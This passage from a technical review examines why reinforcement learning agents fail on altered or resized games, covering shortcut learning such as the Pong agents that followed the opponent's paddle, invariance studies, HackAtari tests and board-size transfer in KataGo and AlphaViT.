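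Underspecification leaves much of this result unexplained. The average fell by 56 points, and the differences between seeds are small by comparison. An arbitrary choice among equally good solutions can explain why one network does a little better than another, but not why all 50 did so badly. Similarly, if training in the jumping game picked at random between the two rules, some agents should have learned the distance rule, yet Tachet des Combes and colleagues found the same failure with two algorithms and several network designs. Training therefore seems to favour particular kinds of solution.

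### Why the easy solution is often a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such solutions shortcuts, meaning rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. They trained a small, fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task in at least three ways. It could use the shape, the location, or the number of white pixels, which differed because the moons were smaller than the stars.

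The network did no better than guessing on pictures with the objects in new places, so it had learned the location rule. New pictures with the same arrangement could not have shown which rule it had learned. Changing the sizes of the objects at random would likewise expose a network that counted white pixels. Size can therefore be a shortcut as well as something a network should ignore. If the dangerous enemies in a game are always large, an agent may learn to avoid large objects, and it would then run from harmless objects once someone enlarges the picture.

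Kayhan and van Gemert's single-filter convolutional network could tell one corner of a picture from another. Geirhos and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they say that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from taking the location shortcut.

A network's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some solutions rather than others. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to four sources: the network's structure, the training data, the measure of error and the method of adjusting the weights. The usual method, gradient descent, tends to find simple functions first, and a common measure of error for classifiers does little to make the network learn further cues once one is sufficient. These functions are simple for the network, but not necessarily for a person. A person would describe the distance rule in fewer words than a list of six jump points, but a fully connected layer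 can store the six points more easily because it has separate weights for each position.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, more data of the same kind rarely removes a shortcut, because the new data usually contains the same misleading regularity. The remedy has to break that regularity, as random placement did for position. The next section describes a shortcut in Pong that went unnoticed while researchers tested agents only on the original game.

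### Invariance follows the variation in the training data

If reward or accuracy alone does not determine a network's invariances, the next question is which ones ordinary training tends to produce. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, compared image classifiers before and after training on ImageNet. They transformed each picture and measured how much the network's internal description of it changed, relative to the typical difference between its descriptions of two unrelated pictures. They tested ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and learns how to combine them.

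Training made both kinds of network more invariant to shifts and to changes in appearance, such as brightness, but less invariant to rotation and shear. Average invariance to zooming in did not change, although the results became less variable. Even the usual random cropping and enlarging barely increased invariance to scale. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the network's structure or the augmentation, because the networks mostly became invariant to the ways ImageNet photographs of the same kind of object differ.

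A person who has learned that characters stay the same when someone rotates the page does not have to relearn this for each character. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested whether networks also apply a learned invariance to every class they recognize. They used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, to build training sets in which the most common class had 4,828 examples and the rarest had 5. In one set they rotated every character by a random angle, in another they varied the brightness of the background, and in a third they varied the thickness of the strokes. They then made further changes of the same type to new characters and measured how much the network's label probabilities shifted.

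In all three sets, the networks were much less invariant on rare classes than on common ones. Showing the rare examples more often reduced the gap but did not close it. The trend was the same when Zhou and colleagues gave every class the same number of original characters and varied only the number of transformed copies. So the cause was mainly a lack of variety in the transformations, since showing the same five rotated characters again adds no new angles. This suggests that a game-playing agent that has seen small and large versions of one enemy may still fail to recognize a large version of another.

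Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, offer a theory of why this happens. In their main experiment, a network trains on handwritten digits in eight orientations, 45 degrees apart, but one digit never appears upright. A network that had learned rotation from the other nine digits could recognize the missing upright digit. Perin and Deny tested a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. All three recognized the missing upright digit far less often than new examples of the orientations they had trained on. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

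The theory treats networks with infinitely many units in each layer, which behave like a simpler method called kernel regression. The output for a new picture x is

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + …,

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the training pictures, k measures how similar two pictures are, and training sets only the numbers α. The network's structure fixes k in advance. Seeing a 3 in every orientation therefore does nothing to make an upright 5 more similar to a tilted 5. The network gets the upright 5 right only if the nearest tilted ones already resemble it more than other digits do. Perin and Deny derive two conditions for this: the classes must be sufficiently distinct, and the training examples must cover the transformation densely enough. In their experiments, accuracy on the missing digit did rise as they added more angles.

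The theory does not strictly apply to real networks, which have finitely many units and whose effective measure of similarity changes during training. Perin and Deny acknowledge this but report that the theory predicted the results of their ordinary networks well. Experiments on rotated digits are not enough to establish their broader conclusion that standard networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry their designers did not build in. But the second condition fits the jumping game, where random placement supplied positions one pixel apart.

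It also suggests that size is harder than rotation. Rotations form a circle, so a missing angle always has neighbours on both sides, whereas a new size can fall outside the training range. An agent trained on screens of 60, 70 and 80 pixels may manage 75 by interpolation, but 160 is far beyond the largest size it has seen.

### DQN and PPO learn different invariances

The training algorithm matters too. Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, trained agents to walk to a goal on a 7-by-7 board, including the walls, and then moved the goal to a cell where it had never been in training. Agents trained with deep Q-learning, the method behind DQN, on 1 to 16 combinations of start and goal completed only 5% to 9% of the new games. Agents trained with REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy directly, completed 18% to 28%.

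In Charniak's explanation, the agents fail much like the lookup table in the jumping game. When the goal moves, only two cells of the input change, so the input still most resembles training inputs with the agent in the same place, and the agent heads for an old goal. The gap in scores between Q-learning and REINFORCE is harder to interpret. The Q-learning agents always took the action with the highest estimate, so a small error could trap them in a loop, moving up from one cell and back down from the next. REINFORCE agents sample actions from the policy's probabilities, which lets them escape. Charniak notes that random choices also helped the Q-learning agents greatly, so the gap need not mean that the networks learned different things.

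In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) looked inside the networks instead. They trained one network with DQN and another with PPO on a maze in which the agent must make six left-or-right choices to reach a goal. PPO is a widely used algorithm that improves the policy directly and estimates future reward only as an aid. Both networks had the same two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, received the same pictures of the maze, and learned to solve it consistently.

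Halvagal and colleagues then recorded each network's internal response to every position in the maze and measured how similar the responses were within two kinds of pairs. In *equivalent pairs*, a homomorphism of the maze maps both positions to the same state of a smaller problem, so they have the same value, but the best action may differ. In *same-action pairs*, the positions share a best action but may be at very different distances from the goal. After training, DQN's responses were similar for equivalent pairs and much less similar for same-action pairs, while PPO showed the opposite pattern.

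Equivalent pairs and same-action pairs overlap, which could have confused the comparison. Of all pairs of positions, 2.4% are equivalent and 30% share the best action. Among the equivalent pairs, 62% also share the best action, so the overlap is about 1.5% of all pairs and only 5% of the same-action pairs. This overlap explains why DQN showed some similarity for same-action pairs, but it is far too small to explain PPO's result.

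DQN also learns from a store of old experience, while PPO uses only recent experience from its current policy. To find out which difference mattered, Halvagal and colleagues trained a deep version of SARSA, which estimates values like DQN but learns from fresh experience like PPO. On a smaller maze, its responses resembled DQN's. This is good evidence that the learning objective, not the source of the data, made DQN's responses differ from PPO's.

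Outside the maze, the evidence is weaker. In Pong, Halvagal and colleagues compared pictures with copies flipped upside down. DQN's responses to these pairs were only slightly more similar than its responses to random pairs, and PPO's were no more similar. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, both algorithms responded similarly to states that required the same action, and only DQN showed extra similarity for mirrored states.

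Halvagal and colleagues also tested whether training on one Atari game helped with another. DQN agents pretrained on Space Invaders scored 5.45 on Breakout, compared with 4.15 without pretraining, but the same pretraining lowered their Pong score from 11.78 to 5.89. PPO agents scored lower after pretraining in five of six combinations. Each result averages only three runs. The agents also received further training on the second game, so the results don't measure zero-shot generalization. The two algorithms reached different scores even without pretraining, and Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between DQN's internal symmetry and its better transfer as a correlation.

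DQN's similarity also falls short of full invariance. The best actions differ in 38% of the equivalent pairs, so the network must keep some information about orientation. That information could have an orderly, equivariant form, but Halvagal and colleagues leave that question for later work.

Neither grouping states by value nor grouping them by action is clearly better for a change of size. An image zoom preserves both the value of a state and the best directional action, so either grouping would let a network treat the original and its enlargement alike, provided it had trained on both. A larger board can change the value while leaving the best action the same. Suppose the goal is straight ahead and worth one point, and each step of delay reduces its value by 1%. The value is about 0.90 at ten steps and about 0.67 at forty, but the right action is still to walk forward. Grouping by action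 favours treating these positions alike, while grouping by value requires the network to keep them apart and estimate a value lower than any it met on the small board. PPO might therefore cope better with larger boards, even though DQN did better in the Atari transfer tests. Halvagal and colleagues did not move any agent between mazes of different sizes, so this prediction remains untested.

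## What tests on altered games have found

Researchers have tested trained agents on altered games since at least 2017. They have moved, added, removed and recoloured objects, and changed how objects behave. They have rarely changed the size of anything, and none of the tests described below isolates the effect of size. The results still matter for rescaling, because they show how an agent can earn a high score with a rule that breaks after a small change. They also suggest how to tell whether an agent fails because its rule was bad or because the altered game is harder.

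### Moved and added objects

Several early tests used Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball into rows of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) moved the paddle closer to the bricks in one variant and put a wall in the middle of the court in another. Without further training, a deep agent that had learned from pixels lost most of its score, while their own Schema Network kept most of its score. The Schema Network receives a list of objects instead of a picture, learns rules about what happens when the objects touch, and uses those rules to plan its moves.

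Moving the paddle is a proportion change in the strict sense, because it shortens the distance between paddle and bricks and changes nothing else. But it also puts the paddle in rows of the screen where the agent had never seen it. Either the shorter distance or the unfamiliar position could cause a low score, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Two studies from 2018 found that agents trained on the ordinary version of a game did badly on altered versions. Gamrian and Goldberg drew extra lines and shapes on the Breakout screen. Farebrother and colleagues used the alternative modes built into some Atari games, which change features such as the number and speed of the enemies.

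Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran more controlled tests with Amidar, a game where the player walks along a grid of lines and earns points for each line segment covered for the first time, while five enemies patrol the same lines. Witty and colleagues wrote their own copy of the game so they could set every object's position. They trained an improved version of DQN on the ordinary game, then made one change at a time before play began. For comparison, they trained a separate agent on each altered game.

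| Change to Amidar | Size of the change | Score of an agent trained on the altered game, as a share of the ordinary score |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line segment | one, at a random place | 94% |
| Move the player's starting point | any free tile away from the enemies | 90% |
| Fill in segments in advance | one to four of the 88 | 77% |
| Move an enemy along its path | 1 to 20 steps | 74% |
| Remove enemies | one to four of the five | 14% |

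The agent trained on the ordinary game did worst when some segments were already filled in or when the player started somewhere new. It mostly stood still, and it often lost without covering any segments. In one example, filling in one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, although the board was closer to completion. Agents trained on these two kinds of altered game reached 77% and 90% of the ordinary score, so the changes had not made the game much harder.

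Witty and colleagues distinguish between states that an agent could have reached by playing differently and states that no sequence of actions could produce. To create reachable but unfamiliar states, they let a person or another agent play the first few hundred steps, or forced the agent to take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of a game. The agent performed better in these states than under the changes in the table, none of which could have occurred in training. Resizing the game is the same kind of change as those in the table, because no action in the original game changes its size.

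In unfamiliar states, the agent also always overestimated how much reward it would collect, and the larger the overestimate, the lower its score. Its errors in the ordinary game were small and centred on zero. The overestimates may explain why it stood still. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will pick "stay" if that estimate is wrongly the highest, and it will keep picking "stay" if the screen barely changes, because the estimates will barely change either.

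More varied training helped more than any change to the network. When Witty and colleagues began each training game with 50 random actions, the agent scored nearly twice as high on all five kinds of altered game. Among the smaller networks they tried, the one with half as many units in the fully connected layers improved most. This fits the earlier explanation that separate weights for every position make memorizing easy, but the evidence is weak because shrinking a layer changes other things too. Training until the score stopped rising gave slightly worse results on altered games than stopping earlier.

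### Changing a game through its memory

Researchers had to rewrite Amidar by hand, which is slow work for a large set of games. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters the original Atari games, whose source code is not openly available. An Atari game keeps its current state in a small working memory, where one cell may hold the height of a paddle and another the colour of a car. Earlier projects had worked out what many of these cells store. HackAtari overwrites selected cells during play, and the game's own program then runs and draws the altered version.

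Edits can be simple, as in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road with ten lanes of traffic. Memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and writing the same number into each makes the cars travel side by side at the same speed.

Other edits take more care. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50, but only changing cell 21 moves the paddle, because the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step without using it. To make the opponent stand still after it returns the ball, HackAtari has to compare the ball's position at successive steps and keep writing the opponent's old height back into memory while the ball is travelling towards the agent. The opponent can move again once the agent has hit the ball.

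The edits fall into three groups. Some apply at every step, like the one in Pong, some apply only when a game starts, like a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man, and some replace the reward without changing the game. The 2024 version of HackAtari offered 50 variations of 16 games, none of which resizes the frame that reaches the network.

### The shortcut in Pong

When researchers altered the opponent in Pong, they found that agents with near-perfect scores had been following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Ordinary testing had missed this shortcut. TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts* attributes the finding to a 2024 paper by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues.

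The shortcut works because the computer-controlled opponent tracks the ball. Suppose the opponent returns the ball at row 20 and it reaches the agent's side at row 60. The opponent moves with the ball, so an agent that copies the opponent's height will also be near row 60 when the ball arrives. The altered opponent stays at row 20, so an agent that copies it is 40 rows away from the ball and loses the point.

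This is the same ambiguity as in the jumping game of the previous section. "Go where the ball is" and "go where the opponent is" earn almost the same reward in training, so the reward does not determine which one the agent learns. A person watching the agent play would see nothing wrong. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most affect the network's output, did not reveal the problem either. Delfosse and colleagues report that the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seems consistent with sensible play. The maps show which objects affect the decision, but not how the network uses them.

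The shortcut also makes scores on a rescaled Pong hard to interpret. If the image is zoomed, the opponent still tracks the ball, so following the opponent still works, and a good score would not prove that the agent had learned to return balls at any size. If only the ball's speed doubled, the opponent might fall behind the ball, and an agent that copied the opponent would too. Its score would drop even if its network recognized fast balls easily. A test of scale in Pong therefore has to vary the opponent separately.

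### Why simplified games are informative

A lower score on an altered game can mean that the agent learned a poor strategy or that the game has become harder. Testing the agent on an easier version helps to tell which. For example, an opponent that stands still is easier to beat, so an agent that follows the ball should score at least as well as before. If its score falls anyway, its strategy is the likely cause.

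This reasoning depends on the game being easier for the agent, which Delfosse and colleagues checked in two ways. They trained new agents directly on the altered games, and they had people learn the original games and then play both versions. The table gives the scores of agents trained with PPO, the policy-improving algorithm from the previous section. Each score is an average over three training runs of 10 million frames.

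| Altered game | PPO, original game | Same agents, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, one usable arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Freeway, cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
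| Freeway, cars in one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Frostbite, ice stands still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

Pong gives the clearest result. The original agents' scores fell by 28.6 points, on a scale from −21 to 21, when they faced the lazier opponent, but agents trained against that opponent scored 18.1. The same kind of network can therefore play the altered game well, so the original agents failed because of what they had learned. Ms. Pac-Man and Boxing show the same pattern, although the new maze in Ms. Pac-Man is not necessarily easier and losing the use of an arm made Boxing harder for people.

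Comparing agents with their own earlier scores can also hide a failure. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between blocks of ice, the score fell by only 15% when the ice stopped moving. But agents trained on still ice averaged 991, and the original agents scored about 27% of that, though this figure is rough because the three Frostbite runs varied widely. Benjamins and colleagues recommended comparing agents with others trained on the altered game for this reason.

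The drops in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are the most dramatic but the weakest evidence. The original agents scored zero, but so did agents trained on the altered games and agents that acted at random. In Kangaroo, the player climbs to the top of the level to rescue a young kangaroo, but can also earn points by punching monkeys. The altered game has no enemies, so the agent can't earn the points it had learned to collect. The reward for finishing the level remains, and people find it easily because they understand what a ladder is for. The supposedly simpler game is harder for an agent that learns by trial and error, because it may never reach the top by accident and would then have no reward to learn from.

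The same caution applies to the last row of the Amidar table. An agent trained with fewer enemies reached only 14% of the ordinary score, so a poor result by the original agent on that version would be weak evidence about its strategy.

The figures for people are less reliable than those for the agents, because each averages as few as three players. In Pong, Freeway with equal speeds, and Space Invaders, the improvements are small compared with the differences between players. The table also compares changes in score, which are not the same as skill. Although the agents became much worse, PPO's average of −12.6 against the lazier Pong opponent is about what people managed, and its 1.9 in one-armed Boxing is well above theirs.

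### The larger comparison with people

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to more algorithms, 15 games and many more players. One agent, IMPALA, learns from many copies of a game running in parallel. When the games were simplified, it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, while people improved on 13.

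The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another, and the number of variations as both 30 and 32. Neither discrepancy is large enough to affect the main result. The finding that people usually benefit from the changes is now based on more than a hundred participants rather than a handful.

Delfosse and Blüml (2025) summarize the study on a project page of the same title. They mention that agents fail to cross the road in Freeway when the cars are visible but stationary, even though walking straight ahead is safe. One possible reason, which the page does not establish, is that agents learned to wait until a nearby car has passed. This rule would have worked throughout training, where every car eventually moved on, but with stationary cars an agent following it could wait until time runs out.

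The experiments do not fully support the paper's title, although the paper defines intelligence narrowly, as the ability to adapt when a familiar task is simplified. The results do show that a high score on an Atari game is poor evidence that an agent will play an easier version well. The agents learned only from the games, so the finding may not apply to systems with broader training.

Another variation moves the shields in Space Invaders by 1 or 3 pixels. The player hides behind these shields from the aliens' fire, and a person could easily adjust to the shift. The shift causes problems for the standard Atari network because of its strides, as an earlier section explained. An agent that had memorized a safe column might also stand just beyond the shield's edge. Because this variation changes only the shields' position, it doesn't test how an agent would handle larger or smaller shields.

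### Recoloured bricks and other cues

Colour is a useful comparison because it almost never affects the right action in these games. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recoloured the bricks in Breakout and tested ten agents for each of four algorithms. They measured the change in score as

Δr = (score on the altered game − score on the original game) / score on the original game,

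so −1 means that the agent lost everything and 0 means that the change made no difference. For DQN and a close relative called QR-DQN, Δr approached −1. For PPO and A2C, which both adjust the policy directly, it stayed near 0. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which covers a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of them.

Beylier and colleagues found a likely explanation using importance maps, which estimate how much of the network's output depends on each object. All four algorithms first came to rely more on the ball and the paddle. Later in training, DQN and QR-DQN shifted back towards the bricks, which eventually accounted for about 60% of the total importance, compared with about 20% for PPO and A2C. The recolouring therefore affected only the agents that relied most on the bricks. This is stronger evidence than an importance map alone,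 because the maps predicted which agents would fail. Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the store of old experience that DQN and QR-DQN learn from.

However, PPO is sensitive to some colour changes. In the Freeway test above, giving all the cars one colour lowered its score from 31.4 to 24.6, a Δr of −0.22. Both results make sense if an agent tolerates changes to objects it makes little use of. An agent can play Breakout fairly well by watching the ball, but in Freeway it cannot ignore the cars. If the same holds for size, the drop in score from resizing an object would depend on how much the agent relies on that object, and a test that resizes only one object would not show the agent's general tolerance for changes in size.

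Agents may also keep responding to things that earn them no reward. Beylier and colleagues built a version of Pong with a second ball that never affected the reward. Agents trained on it mostly played the rewarded ball, but they sometimes went for the other in tests where they could reach either ball but not both. Hitting the second ball was never penalized in training, so they had little reason to learn to ignore it.

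Another experiment shows how a fixed layout can lead an agent to neglect what it sees. A simulated arm had to press one of four coloured buttons, depending on the colour of a display. When the buttons never moved, the agents relied heavily on their sense of the arm's joints. When the buttons shifted by 10 centimetres at random during training, the agents could not memorize positions and relied more on the picture of the buttons. But they had not yet learned to do this task well, scoring −4.5 on average compared with 76.4 for agents with fixed buttons.

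### Agents that work from lists of objects

According to TU Darmstadt, current agents that receive a list of objects instead of a picture also did poorly on the simplified games. In Pong, such a list might contain the coordinates of the ball and both paddles. Using a list would seem to remove many of the problems above, since it involves no pixels, colours or strides.

Giving the network a list of objects is not enough to prevent the Pong shortcut, because the list contains the opponent's height as well as the ball's, and both predict the right move in training. If anything, the shortcut becomes easier to learn, since the network no longer has to find the opponent in the picture. A designer can read the list and delete the opponent's height, which is unnecessary for returning the ball, but this requires knowing in advance which objects matter.

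The Schema Network's success in Breakout may therefore come less from its list of objects than from learning what causes what and planning for the current situation. A network that maps the list directly to an action does neither, so after a change it applies whatever rule it memorized. Witty and colleagues take the Schema Network as proof that reinforcement learning can extrapolate with a suitable representation. The comparison does not show that the representation alone would be enough, because the two programs differed both in their representation and in how they used it. A later section describes how to build inputs from objects and which units to use.

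### The advantage of prior knowledge

One could object that the comparison with people is unfair. A person who plays Freeway already knows that moving cars are dangerous and stationary ones are harmless, and would not do well without that knowledge. PPO starts with random weights and has only ever seen the game.

The objection correctly explains the difference. People and agents did not have the same experience, so the experiments do not show that people learn better from the same experience. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents might benefit from additional modules such as vision-language models, which have learned from large collections of pictures and text and could supply some of the missing knowledge.

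The objection about prior knowledge has less force against the claim that the agents learned the wrong rule, at least in Pong, because that claim doesn't depend on a comparison with human players. Agents trained against the lazier opponent scored 18.1, while agents trained against the ordinary one scored −12.6. Neither group had prior knowledge, and only their training games differed. Following the ball also requires no knowledge of the world, and the ball was on the screen in every training frame.

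In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, by contrast, the only evidence that the game became easier comes from people. Removing the enemies helps a player who knows about ladders, but may not help a learner who doesn't. The player still has to climb to the top of the level in both games, and PPO scored zero even after training on the altered version. The objection therefore holds for these games, and the agents' scores of zero are as much evidence that reward is hard to find as that the agents learned a bad strategy.

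### The nearest tests to a change of size

Sorting the tests by what they altered shows how little they reveal about rescaling.

| What changed | Examples | Relation to size |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | wall in Breakout, extra line in Amidar, new maze in Ms. Pac-Man | none |
| Position | Breakout paddle, Amidar starting point, Space Invaders shields | may change a distance, but also puts objects in new places |
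| Number of objects | fewer enemies in Amidar and Kangaroo, no barrels in Donkey Kong | none |
| Behaviour | opponent in Pong, ice in Frostbite | none |
| Colour | bricks in Breakout, cars in Freeway | none |
| Speed | cars in Freeway, projectiles in Carnival | partial physical rescaling |

The changes in speed come closest to rescaling the game. Giving all the cars in Freeway one speed alters the ratio between the time a car takes to pass and the time the chicken takes to cross its lane, which is a physical rescaling of part of the game by the first section's definitions. PPO's score fell from 31.4 to 20.4, while agents trained on the altered traffic reached 29.1, so the change did not make the game much harder. But the cars also drove side by side, which the agents had never seen. To isolate speed, a test would have to multiply every car's speed by the same factor and keep their spacing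 the same.

None of the tests in the table changes the number of pixels used to draw a game or makes an object larger. Enlarging or shrinking the whole frame would be a poor test for Atari agents, because the usual preprocessing resizes every frame to a fixed size and so undoes most of the change. A useful test would have to change the size of the game within the frame.

The random placement used in the jumping game suggests how to do this. A researcher could train an agent on a game drawn at one size but at random positions inside a larger frame, then test it with the game drawn larger or smaller in the same frame. The agent would already be used to the border and to changes in position, so a fall in score would be due to the new size or to details lost when the game was shrunk. Training another agent at the smaller size would show whether those details were necessary.

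Lengthening the paddle would change the game's proportions while making it easier. A policy that centres the paddle on the ball returns at least as many balls with a longer paddle, provided the paddle moves as fast as before and its extra length does not change how the ball bounces. If a trained agent did worse with the longer paddle, added difficulty could not be the reason. The agent might have failed to recognize the paddle or misjudged its centre. Shrinking the paddle would be less informative, since even a good player would miss more balls.

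The same distinctions apply to agents that operate a computer from screenshots. Doubling the resolution while keeping everything in proportion is an image zoom, and the coordinates of the correct click double too. Shrinking a window is usually different, because the text and buttons keep their size in pixels while the program rearranges them or hides some. If the agent then fails, it may have misjudged a size, or the button it needs may be hidden in a menu. To separate these causes, one could test the agent on the same window arrangement at two resolutions, and then on two arrangements at the same resolution.

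## Agents moved to larger boards and maps

Unlike the games in the Atari tests, some board games are already played at several sizes. Beginners at Go often start on a board of 9 by 9 points and later move to 19 by 19, with the same rules. The larger board enlarges the grid without zooming in, so a stone still fills one cell of the network's input, but there are 361 points instead of 81, and two stones can be 18 columns apart instead of 8. Point totals also grow. If Black holds 55% of the board and White 45%, Black is ahead by about 8 points on the small board and 36 on the large one.

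On a larger board, an agent can reuse anything it learned that depends only on a cell and its neighbours, such as whether a lone stone has an empty point beside it. But as the board grows, distances and totals soon exceed those in its training.

### What a network needs to run on a larger board

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, cannot accept a board even slightly larger than the one it trained on. Its network takes a position and computes a value, which is the expected result of the game, and a probability for each possible move. A tree search uses both to look several moves ahead. Fujita (2024), in *AlphaViT*, traces the restriction to the fully connected layers that compute these outputs. Flattening causes the same problem in the Atari network. A larger board also has more possible moves, so the network needs more outputs as well as more inputs.

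A network can score each cell as a possible move using the same weights everywhere. KataGo, the Go program that Wu introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), uses only convolutional layers for this, so a larger board yields more scores. To estimate the value of a position, it pools each feature map into a few numbers, as some Atari networks do.

Fujita's AlphaViT replaces AlphaZero's convolutional network with a transformer. It turns the small patch of board around each cell into a list of numbers called a token. Attention then updates each token using a weighted average over all the tokens, with weights the network computes from the tokens themselves. A small network, shared across cells, converts each cell's final token into a move score, and an extra token gathers the information used to estimate the position's value. The same learned weights can process boards of 36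 or 64 cells.

In chess, one score per square is not enough, because a move has both a starting square and a destination. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (Rigaux and Kashima, 2024) presents AlphaGateau, a program that treats the board as a graph, with squares as nodes and possible moves as edges. Its network scores each edge. An 8-by-8 board has 64 nodes and 1,858 edges, and a 5-by-5 board has 25 nodes and 455 edges.

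Spatial pyramid pooling, which researchers have also tried in real-time strategy games, is a compromise between pooling and flattening. It divides each feature map several times into fixed numbers of regions, for example 1, 4 and 16, and keeps the highest value in each region. These divisions produce 21 numbers per feature map, whatever its size, and preserve rough positions. But in the finest division, a region covers 3 by 3 cells on a 12-by-12 map and 8 by 8 cells on a 32-by-32 map. An enemy in the same region as the player's base can be up to two columns away on the small map and up to seven on the large one. Because the regions grow with the map, the method suits a zoomed image better than an enlarged grid.

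All these networks produce an output at any size, but their design does not ensure that the output is any good.

### How KataGo handles totals

KataGo's pooling addresses the problem of growing totals. For each feature map, it computes the mean, the mean multiplied by a factor that grows linearly with the board's width, and the maximum. The mean gives a proportion, and the scaled mean helps convert it into a total. The maximum shows whether a feature occurs anywhere on the board, regardless of the board's size.

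Suppose a feature map contains 1 for each of Black's points and −1 for each of White's, with a mean of m. On a board of width b, Black's lead is m × b². The later layers receive m and, in effect, m × b, and they could estimate the lead as

28 × (m × b) − 171 × m.

This gives 81m for a width of 9 and 361m for a width of 19, both exact. For the widths in between, the estimate is at most 15% too high. For a width of 32, it gives 725m, which is 29% below the true lead of 1,024m. A real network learns its own weights and can combine them in more complicated ways, but the example shows how a rule can be accurate for all the sizes in training and become increasingly inaccurate outside them.

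The pooled numbers also let one corner of the board affect the move scores in the opposite corner in a single step. A fully connected layer turns the pooled numbers into one number for each map in a second set, and KataGo adds that number to every cell of the map. Links between distant parts of the board matter in Go because of the ko rule, which forbids a player from immediately recapturing a stone if that would restore the previous position. The player first has to make a threat elsewhere that the opponent must answer.

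According to Fujita, a single KataGo network plays on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19 without additional weights. But Wu trained it on a mix of board sizes, so its strength at those sizes is not zero-shot generalization.

### From small boards to large ones, and back

Fujita's experiments measure zero-shot generalization. For each of three games, he trained separate agents on a small and a large version, then tested each agent on both. The games were Connect 4, in which players drop discs into columns and try to line up four; Gomoku, which requires a line of five stones; and Othello, in which players flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them.

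The results are Elo ratings, which measure players' relative strength. An agent rated d points below its opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where a win counts as 1. The table gives the ratings of the four-layer AlphaViT. The two board sizes have separate rating scales, so only ratings for the same test board are comparable.

| Game | Small and large board | Trained small, tested large | Trained large, tested large | Trained large, tested small | Trained small, tested small |
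|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect 4 | 5×4, 7×6 | 1202 | 1846 | 1517 | 1751 |
| Gomoku | 6×6, 9×9 | 1553 | 1966 | 1645 | 1764 |
| Othello | 6×6, 8×8 | 1482 | 2017 | 1819 | 1963 |

On an Othello board with two extra rows and two extra columns, the agent rates 535 Elo points below one trained at that size. That gap corresponds to an expected score of about 4% against the agent trained on the larger board. AlphaZero, trained on the larger board, had a rating of 1996.

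The agent's play on the large board was still far from random. In Othello and Gomoku, the transferred agents were rated higher than every conventional search program Fujita tested. But in Connect 4, the transferred agent was weaker than a tree search that evaluates positions by playing random moves to the end of the game.

Agents lost far fewer points when they moved to a smaller board, between 119 and 234, compared with 413 to 644 when they moved to a larger one. This is partly because ratings on the small boards are closer together. If we correct for that by setting random play to 0 and an agent trained on the board size being played to 100, the agents that moved to a larger board scored 41 in Connect 4, 67 in Gomoku and 57 in Othello, while those that moved to a smaller one scored 67, 87 and 87.

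A likely reason is that much of what happens on a small board also happens on a large one, but not the reverse. A 6-by-6 Gomoku board has 32 possible lines of five, all close to an edge, while a 9-by-9 board has 140 lines and an open middle.

AlphaViT's position codes may add to the loss. Each token carries a code for its place on the board, and Fujita scales these codes to fit the board size, which would be right if the larger board were a magnified copy of the smaller one. In Othello, however, a disc in a corner can never be flipped, so the cells next to a corner are risky at any board size. Scaling gives the second column of an 8-by-8 board a different code from the second column of a 6-by-6 board.

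Fujita also trained agents on all three games at once, using only the large boards. The AlphaViT agent trained this way did slightly better than the specialist on small Gomoku, but its rating on small Othello was 1090, compared with the specialist's 1819. Its training included three board sizes, but only one per game. The result resembles the finding of Zhou and colleagues that image classifiers do not reliably apply an invariance learned on one class to other classes.

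### Chess on 25 squares

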